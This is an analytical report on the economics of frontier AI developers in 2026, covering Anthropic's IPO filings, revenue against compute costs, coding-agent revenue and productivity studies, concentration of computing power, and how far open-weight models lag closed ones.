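Anthropic's October prospectus covered results up to June. The company amended it on November 2 to add the third quarter, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83, and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

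The table combines quarterly revenue from Sacra with operating results from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first quarter's costs and operating loss are the half-year totals minus the second quarter's figures.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing power and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
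| Revenue per dollar of computing power | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. In the second quarter, revenue exceeded total computing costs by $6.0 billion, which is more than the roughly $4.1 billion the company spent on R&D compute in all of 2025. Staff pay and other costs reduced that surplus, but the company still made an operating profit after paying for current research. GPT-5 had failed an easier test, since its gross profit did not cover the cost of past research.

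Reports of Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin differ because they measure different things at different dates. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeated an adjusted margin of 11%, which Bloomberg had reported from preliminary results. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the November filing put the adjusted margin at 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. Without adjustments, the margin was −3%. The adjustments excluded about $3.1 billion in expenses, of which $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Most of the rest was pay in shares, which is a cost to shareholders even though no cash leaves the company.

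Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, mostly because its convertible notes rose in value, the accounting effect described earlier. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

### Revenue per dollar of computing power

Over all of 2025, Anthropic earned roughly $0.67 for each dollar it spent on computing power, if the reported $6.8 billion of cloud spending is the right comparison. The rise to $2.08 within two quarters of 2026 is very large, but the ratio doesn't measure the margin on selling tokens, because the computing bill also covers research.

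Suppose a company has $100 in revenue and spends $30 on serving and $20 on R&D compute. Its ratio of revenue to these two costs is 2.0. If it halves its R&D compute, the ratio rises to 2.5, even though serving is no more profitable. A rising ratio can come from cheaper serving, higher prices or less research. The ratio also leaves out staff, marketing and the commission that cloud companies keep on sales they handle, which Anthropic records in full, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

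The $5.0 billion spent on expensive short-term capacity could explain most of the ratio's fall to 1.72 in the third quarter. If that capacity cost about 50% more than it would have on long contracts, using long contracts would have saved around $1.7 billion and kept the ratio close to 2.08. Anthropic has not disclosed the actual price difference. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but adding that back raises the ratio only to 1.78.

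A gross margin would be more useful. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that serving tokens cost $2.4 billion in the first half, and that computing and infrastructure for R&D cost $9.7 billion. The second figure is more likely to be the full R&D budget, including researchers' pay, because EconoTimes reports that the company's whole computing and infrastructure bill for those months was only $8.9 billion. If the $2.4 billion is right, Anthropic's gross margin was about 85%, compared with a reported 40% in 2025. That jump is hard to accept without knowing how the accounts treat the cost of serving free users and the cloud companies' commission.

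### Is the research optional?

In these accounts, selling the use of existing models brings in more than the direct cost of serving them. The companies may therefore be choosing to spend the profits on research, and could cut it back if investors lost patience. Or customers may pay only because the models are among the best available, in which case research is as necessary a cost of keeping those customers as chips are.

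Recent sales fit the second reading better. OpenAI's revenue picked up in the quarter when it released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the same quarter, and Mowshowitz attributes this largely to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. But the evidence is far from conclusive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and a company short of capacity could not have served everyone anyway. Growth rates also tend to fall as a company gets bigger, although the amount of revenue Anthropic added fell too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

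Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. But Anthropic released new models throughout that year, so we can't tell from this figure whether those customers would have stayed with the old ones.

OpenAI spends more on R&D than defending its existing sales can explain. It spent about $1.25 billion a month on R&D before GPT-5's release, and its products earned about $0.5 billion a month in gross profit afterwards. Spending that much to protect that profit would make sense only if OpenAI expected the business to become much larger. Some of the spending must therefore be aimed at growth, and OpenAI could in principle cut that part without losing its current customers. How much it could cut depends on what its rivals do, and can't be worked out from the financial figures.

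Sevilla and colleagues think AI companies may well become profitable despite the result for GPT-5. They compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly, and think a developer could slow that loss by specialising, pulling ahead of its rivals or making it harder for customers to switch. In the break-even formula, keeping a model competitive for eight months instead of four has the same effect as doubling its monthly gross profit. They also estimate that advertising could add $2 billion to $15 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue. By August 2026, OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year.

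### Paying for capacity before selling it

Anthropic's October filing listed its computing contracts without giving a total, so estimates varied. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. The November 2 filing gave a figure of $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30. Another amendment on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of this is for computing power and infrastructure.

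AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) notes that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments involves contracts that can still be terminated or that start only if certain conditions are met, so not all of the total is firm debt. But the total also excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports.

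When the commitments fall due matters more than their total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, compared with $39.6 billion for a year of computing at the third quarter's rate. If the $70.7 billion were its whole computing bill, Anthropic would need about $122 billion in revenue over the year to keep earning $1.72 for each dollar spent on computing. Revenue would have to grow about 25% every quarter, roughly half the third quarter's growth rate. The comparison is rough because some payments will buy equipment that lasts for years and Anthropic may also need more short-term capacity. After those twelve months, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through the end of 2030.

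Anthropic can pay the first year's bill even if sales disappoint. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. Its ability to pay in later years depends on customers, and it told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave at short notice.

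Companies that rent computing power to AI developers have the same problem. Oracle has $248 billion of data-centre leases lasting 15 to 19 years, while its customer contracts often last five, according to Fortune (2026).

When a developer pays a fixed bill for computing capacity, it can profit by selling spare capacity below its average cost. Suppose a developer pays $100 million a month for enough capacity to serve 100 trillion tokens, or $1 per million tokens. It sells 60 trillion at $2 per million, which brings in $120 million. A new customer offers to buy another 30 trillion at $0.50 per million. If the developer paid only for the capacity it used, serving this customer would cost $30 million and bring in $15 million, so it should refuse. But it has already paid for the idle chips, so the whole $15 million is extra profit.

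Existing customers may ask for the same price. If the developer had to charge everyone the same, it would need more than $1.33 per million on all 90 trillion tokens to come out ahead. It therefore has good reason to offer the cheap tokens only to customers who commit to large volumes or use them at quiet times. Anthropic already gives discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. These contracts pass some of the developer's fixed commitment on to the customer, who then has the same incentive to find a use for tokens it has already paid for.

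A developer can also use idle capacity for research, so it doesn't have to sell every token it can produce. But research brings in no cash before the next payment is due. A developer with plenty of money can train models when demand is low, while one struggling to pay its cloud bill has a strong reason to sell the capacity instead.

In 2026 Anthropic mostly had more demand than its long-term contracts could serve. Fixed commitments create no pressure to find new sales while demand exceeds capacity. Anthropic will face that pressure if the capacity it has ordered arrives faster than demand grows, and it will then have more reason to favour products that use large numbers of tokens per customer.

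## What do coding agents show about where the revenue comes from?

Software development is probably the largest source of frontier developers' per-token revenue, and one estimate puts its share above 70%. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, brought in only about a quarter of the company's revenue in August 2026, so a lot of the coding revenue probably comes through other products that use its models. Sales are strong evidence that customers want these agents, but the evidence that agents make them more productive or profitable is much weaker. Both the model and the software around it affect sales, and a company that owns its model can undercut one that has to buy tokens.

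### How the products grew

A coding agent takes a task, such as fixing a bug, and works on it with little supervision. It finds the relevant code, edits it and runs the program's tests. If they fail, it reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or it stops trying. A programmer usually reviews the result.

Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, launched in March 2023 and relied heavily on Anthropic's models. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in April, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*.

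| Date | Claude Code, run-rate revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion | – |
| February 2026 | $2.5 billion | under 1 million |
| June 2026 | over $14 billion | over 5 million |
| August 2026 | $15.1 billion | about 20 million |
| October 2026 | – | over 40 million |

The first two revenue figures come from Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, and the June figure comes from 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). The August figure is an outside estimate by the data firm TickerTrends, quoted in DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026).

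OpenAI reports users rather than revenue for Codex. The June number comes from its *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), which also reports that about 20% of users were office workers rather than software developers. In July, OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and began reporting its users together with those of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. The October figure, from 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), is for the two products combined, so some of those 40 million people may never use Codex to write code.

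Claude Code's share of Anthropic's revenue is easier to estimate. Futurum Group puts the company's total run-rate at $14 billion in February 2026, and it was about $65 billion by the end of July. Claude Code's share therefore rose from about 18% to 23%. A Morningstar analyst called it the biggest catalyst for Anthropic's growth. It may have contributed more than any other single product, but about three-quarters of the growth over that period came from elsewhere.

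Some of that other revenue also came from coding. In a July 2026 podcast, SemiAnalysis estimated that coding accounts for more than 70% of frontier developers' API revenue (许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese transcript). (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, and the developer usually charges for it by the token.) In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue was usage-based. If 70% of that came from coding, this coding revenue would be about 55% of Anthropic's total, and at least 32 percentage points would have come from coding outside Claude Code. This is only a rough check, because the 70% is an estimate for several companies and not all usage-based revenue comes through the API.

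Anthropic's own figures also show that some coding customers spend much more than other customers. In the third quarter, Enterprise plan users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. This comparison overstates the difference because it compares the heaviest Claude Code users with the average user of other products.

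OpenAI's recent revenue growth seems to have come mostly from businesses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its enterprise business doubled in the third quarter. Total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to about $10 billion. If Brockman meant that enterprise revenue doubled from the previous quarter, and other revenue stayed level, businesses' share of revenue rose from about half to two-thirds. How much of that growth came from Codex is unknown.

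### Why coding came first

Programmers already work at a computer, and their tasks tend to be clearly defined. DoNews also notes that it is easier to tell whether an agent has finished a coding task than most other office tasks, because software projects often come with tests.

Software tests reduce the cost of failed attempts. In the earlier example where each success cost $22, an employee had to check the failed attempts too. If tests reject those automatically, each success costs $12, with $2 for two attempts and $10 for one check. But tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, and code that passes them can still be hard to maintain.

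The same tests help developers train better coding models, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score attempts. SemiAnalysis estimated that frontier developers would spend a total of well over $10 billion in 2026 on tasks and simulated environments for this kind of training. It said they sometimes paid more than $10,000 for a single high-quality software engineering task, which can take an engineer a whole day to create.

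Programmers also suit the product because they can install a command-line tool, judge its work and write a script to connect it to other systems, without waiting for a finished office application. A coding task takes many steps, so it uses far more tokens than a chatbot's answer. A product with relatively few users can therefore bring in a lot of revenue.

Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to sell agents for other office work. According to Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, customers adopted Claude Cowork, its agent for general office tasks, faster than they did Claude Code at the same stage. The average of less than $75 a month suggests that most people who use Claude for work other than coding still don't give it many long tasks.

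### From flat fees to metering

SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's $200 monthly plan allowed up to about $8,000 of usage at API list prices, and OpenAI's $200 plan about $12,000. Because list prices include the developer's profit, these figures are much larger than the subsidy, though they are often taken as its size.

A plan breaks even when the customer uses this share of the allowance:

break-even use = monthly fee ÷ (allowance at list prices × serving cost as a share of list price)

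SemiAnalysis also estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on API sales was at least 85%, so serving would cost at most 15% of the list price. At 15%, a customer who used the whole $8,000 allowance would cost Anthropic $1,200, for a loss of $1,000, and the plan would break even at about 17% use. SemiAnalysis put the break-even point lower, at 10%, which implies that serving costs 25% of the list price. The two estimates don't agree, but both suggest that Anthropic loses money on customers who use most of their allowance. SemiAnalysis put the break-even point for OpenAI's plan at 5.7% and believed that average use of both companies' $200 plans was well above their break-even points. Neither company has published its figures.

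The 85% margin is about the same as the gross margin implied by Anthropic's reported serving costs for the first half of 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's reading of the prospectus, that margin is so high partly because Anthropic counts computing power for free users and fees to sales partners as sales and marketing. Sales and marketing cost $3.8 billion in total. If all of that were counted as a serving cost instead, the gross margin would still be about 62%.

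Developers have responded by charging their largest customers by usage. Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 per employee per month, and the customer pays for all model usage separately at API rates. SemiAnalysis said some startups avoid this by buying individual subscriptions on a company card and buying another when they reach the limit. A larger company may not be able to do the same, because it needs the security and administrative controls of a business plan.

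Subscriptions have grown as a share of Anthropic's revenue, so metering has not replaced them. They provided 17% of revenue in 2025, about 20% in the first half of 2026, and about 22% in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure comes from subtracting the first half from the nine-month figures. These totals combine business and individual subscriptions, so they don't show whether the $200 plans are growing.

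The pricing method also determines who benefits when a model becomes more efficient. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer who pays by the token would need to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much as before. Under a flat fee, Anthropic would keep the savings from any reduction in tokens, unless the customer then used the agent more.

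### Do customers get their money's worth?

Rising sales show that customers expect agents to be useful, but customers can misjudge how much time agents save them. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools, mainly Cursor with Claude models. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still thought it had saved 20%.

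In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up study with newer tools. It estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for programmers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. These results are more encouraging than the first trial's, but they also predate the current models. The study measured the time each task took, so it misses any benefit from running several agents at once or taking on work that would otherwise not be done.

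Newer models still fall short on some kinds of professional work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is a demanding test of whether a model could replace staff, and a model that fails it can still produce a useful draft.

The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test of 91 tasks in which the older Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3%. The model cost more than $31 per task, or over $1,000 for each task it fully solved. Stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several documents. A customer would have to spend time checking for such mistakes, though many of the incomplete answers may still have had some value.

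However, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more real freelance projects than earlier ones. A project counts as completed only if human evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a paid professional's work. The projects range from architecture and video to data analysis, so they are better evidence of whether agents can spread beyond coding than of how useful they are to programmers.

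In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI revenue has still grown rapidly, but it comes from relatively few customers. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. If those companies spend more and profit more from it, Anthropic's sales can rise sharply while the share of companies reporting an effect stays the same. The survey measures company-wide profit and covers all uses of AI, so it is weak evidence for or against coding agents.

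Some employers have started to limit spending. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported around June that some organisations had cut back on Claude Code because of its cost. SemiAnalysis found that some companies set a budget for each employee and others set a monthly total for everyone. Its analysts thought most employees never came near their limits and the budgets mainly affected a few heavy users.

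They also thought many of the rules were misguided, such as telling sales staff to write emails with a cheaper model. A rough calculation supports them. At Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, an email with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs 1 cent. The 50-step coding session described earlier would cost about $1.38 for input alone, even if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. It therefore makes sense for a company that wants to cut its bill to look at long agent sessions before emails.

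SemiAnalysis cited data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showing that the top 1% of companies spend about $100,000 per employee per year on AI. A SemiAnalysis analyst argued that companies spending this much must be getting a good return. High spending alone is not strong evidence of that. A company might well stop paying such a large bill if it saw no benefit, but METR's first trial shows that even experienced users can think a tool is saving them time when it is slowing them down.

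### The model or the product around it?

The software around a coding model gives it instructions, provides tools for searching and editing files, and decides what stays in the transcript. The cleanest way to measure its contribution is to keep the model the same and change only the software, as Yang, Jimenez and colleagues did in *SWE-agent* (2024), using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software problems. The model solved 11% of the problems with an ordinary command line and 18% with tools designed for it, an increase of almost two-thirds. The effect could be much smaller with current models, which are better at using ordinary tools, and solving more problems doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue.

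Competition between Cursor and Claude Code provides some commercial evidence. 鲍 reports in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* that many programmers announced on social media that they were leaving Cursor for Claude Code. By February 2026, Claude Code's run-rate revenue was about $500 million higher than Cursor's. Both products gave programmers access to Claude models, so access to a better model can't easily explain why they switched. They may have preferred Claude Code's software or found it cheaper to use.

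Anthropic had a large price advantage over Cursor. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, a customer who used the full allowance of a $200 plan cost Anthropic about $1,200 to $2,000. To offer the same allowance, Cursor would have had to buy $8,000 of tokens at list prices, though it may have received a discount because of its size. Cursor's gross margin was negative, and an employee said Cursor had once provided 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor's product was popular, but much of the money it earned went to Anthropic, which supplied its models.

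Even so, the product was valuable. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports that SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares, about 22 times Cursor's reported run-rate revenue of $2.7 billion. By then Cursor also had its own coding model, built on an open-weight one, so SpaceX was paying for more than the editor. SpaceX may also have wanted Cursor's data. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the company's Grok models had improved significantly after training on a large amount of that data.

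Codex's growth is harder to interpret because OpenAI kept improving the model and the software together. 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) attributes the slow start to both, saying that programmers preferred Claude for large projects and that Codex worked poorly on Windows. Starting in February 2026, OpenAI released a stronger coding model and a desktop app. On July 9, it released GPT-5.6, moved Codex into the ChatGPT app and introduced ChatGPT Work. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work reached 8 million weekly users within days. OpenAI also removed a five-hour usage limit, which made the product more attractive regardless of the model's quality.

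Within hours of OpenAI's announcement that it had passed 7 million users, Anthropic extended a discount on Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%. It evidently took the risk of losing customers seriously. But TickerTrends' estimates show Claude Code's run-rate revenue staying between about $14.3 billion and $14.5 billion from July 6 to August 3 and rising to $15.1 billion a week later. TickerTrends estimates that Codex grew by 20.8% and Claude Code by 5.2% over the four weeks to August 10.

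If many customers had abandoned Claude Code, its revenue would probably have fallen. More likely, most existing customers stayed while new customers and new work went to Codex. Sacra reports that companies often pay for both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. They can do this without cancelling anything, so a developer's growth may slow long before it loses many customers.

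Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% leaves out people with Claude Pro and Max subscriptions, according to 华尔街见闻. These subscribers pay month by month and can try a rival's agent without asking an employer, so the figure doesn't rule out more switching among individuals.

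## Who holds capability when models are sold as a service?

A few companies hold the strongest AI models and a growing share of the world's computing power, but anyone can download models that are only about three to seven months behind. Five frontier developers used roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of them rent chips, including Anthropic, which now rents a large part of its capacity from SpaceX, a competitor. Companies that can't train a frontier model can adapt an open-weight one, and several have allegedly copied part of a closed model's ability by training on its answers.

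### Weights, chips and access

A company that has a model's weights (its parameters) can copy the model, change it and use it indefinitely. It still needs chips to run the model, and the number it owns or rents determines how many copies it can run at once. A company that sells a model as a service usually keeps the weights and controls access, so it can turn customers away, limit their use or withdraw the model. Its customers can build products on the model without the weights or the chips, but only while the seller lets them.

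How much control a customer has depends on where it gets its tokens.

| Source of tokens | Who runs the model | Who can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app or API | The developer, often on rented chips | The developer |
| A cloud company's service | Usually the cloud company | The developer or the cloud company |
| An independent host of open-weight models | The host | The host, but others can offer the same model |
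| A router, which forwards requests | Any of the companies above | The router or the company behind it |
| The customer's own or rented chips, with open weights | The customer | At most, the company that rents out the chips |

Developers use this control. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A developer can also keep its strongest model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026, or use it only inside the company. It can also compete with businesses that build on its models, as Anthropic did with Cursor when it launched Claude Code, which gets its tokens at cost.

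### How concentrated is computing power?

Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column shows each middle estimate as a share of 16 million, Epoch AI's main estimate of the number of H100 equivalents in operation worldwide.

| Developer | Middle estimate, million H100s | 90% range | Share of world total |
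|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 | – | 38% |

The shares depend on how quickly buyers start using new chips. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in use, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use. If the delay is six months, about 12 million were in use, and the five developers used 51% of them. The estimates also leave out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which could be up to another 5% of the world total.

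OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google, by contrast, owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than twice what DeepMind used. About half of Google's capacity went to its cloud business, which uses some of it to run Gemini models for business customers and provides the rest to other companies, including competitors.

The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total between them and keep up this pace. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The result is sensitive to small differences in growth. If the world total instead grows 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022,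 doubling takes 3.6 years. The two companies also can't keep growing faster than the industry once they use most of its chips.

Computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Some companies in countries with few chips can rent computing power abroad, unless governments restrict this through licensing.

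### Renting chips from a rival

SpaceX develops the Grok models and owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026, it agreed to rent some of this capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was also training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the sites it was renting to Anthropic.

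Under the deal, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor SpaceX. That is about a quarter of the computing power Anthropic used in December 2025, and about half of what SpaceX's own AI division used. Anthropic needed more chips to serve its customers, and SpaceX had some to spare.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what the two companies told the US securities regulator. In June, the lease covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips across both sites, at about $5.30 per chip-hour. Epoch AI assumed at most $3 an hour for the H100s that trained GPT-4.5. The comparison probably overstates the premium, because some of the chips may be newer and faster than H100s, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price.

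Under the June terms, either company could end the lease with 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models. By October, the companies had agreed on a much larger deal. Anthropic will pay up to $120.5 billion, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. That is $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic spends on all its computing power and infrastructure at the third quarter's rate. Neither company can give notice under one agreement before January 2027, or under the other before March 2027.

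SpaceX could therefore take back all the chips by the end of May 2027, so Anthropic has much less control over them than over its own weights. But SpaceX would lose a lot of money unless it quickly found another customer for them. One unnamed customer, reportedly Anthropic, accounted for about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts SpaceX's AI revenue that quarter at $7.6 billion, so Anthropic probably provided about two-thirds of it. The $5.0 billion also matches what Anthropic spent on expensive short-term capacity that quarter, which suggests that most of that capacity came from SpaceX.

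SpaceX's agreement to buy Cursor complicated the relationship further. SpaceX is now Anthropic's landlord and competes with Claude through Grok, and Cursor was once one of Anthropic's largest customers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to find when a closed model first did equally well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

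This lag grows by a day every day until a developer releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so the lag at release has no clear trend.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average of four months between January and May 2026, which is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

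In cybersecurity, the lag is longer. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases that estimate on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates use different tests, so Lee and Barry's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the lag grew again.

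Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may tune their models to the public tests, or the questions may have been in the training data. The analysis used only about 110 results, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

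Even a short lead over open-weight models can be worth a lot. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that open-weight models greatly reduce the price of a task once they can do it, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable ones. Many customers therefore keep paying for the best model. This fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's rapid revenue growth in a year when open-weight models were never far behind.

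Even a few months' delay in the spread of dangerous abilities gives some protection, because defenders can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had undercut the case for restricting access to the strongest models. But the fixes must also reach users quickly. In an Epoch AI test described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

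### Who runs and adapts open models?

Anyone can download open weights, but running a large model is expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, so at the same precision K3.1 Pro's would take up about 1,500. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 19 of them just to hold the parameters, which costs about $330,000 a year at $2 an hour each. Many companies can afford that, but few individuals can. More people can run smaller models, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer chips matched frontier performance within a year.

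Customers can avoid the fixed cost by buying tokens from an independent host, which downloads open-weight models and sells their use. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. All providers together may process 5 billion tokens a second, or about 430 trillion a day, which would make Fireworks' share about 9%, although companies may count repeated input differently.

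An open-weight model is not always cheaper than a closed one. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Open weights also let customers keep the same model when they switch to another host or to their own chips, which is a more lasting advantage than a lower price.

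A 2025 study by OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that open-weight models processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late that year. This figure excludes ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, and requests that customers send directly to a developer or cloud company. OpenRouter's customers probably use open-weight models more than most, since they chose a service that makes it easy to change models. But the figure also excludes companies that run open-weight models on their own chips, which biases it downward.

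A share of tokens can also be very different from a share of spending. If open-weight models process a third of the tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they account for only about 5% of spending.

Open weights spread the ability to run a model more widely than the ability to make one. A host that serves a Kimi model, for example, depends on Moonshot to make the next one. Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models and describes a far more crowded field of open-weight developers, but a few open-weight models get most of the use.

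Cursor's coding model, Composer, is an example of what an application company can gain from open weights. Cursor reportedly started with one of Moonshot's Kimi models and trained it further for programming. This spared Cursor the cost of pre-training and let it use its own knowledge of how programmers work with an agent.

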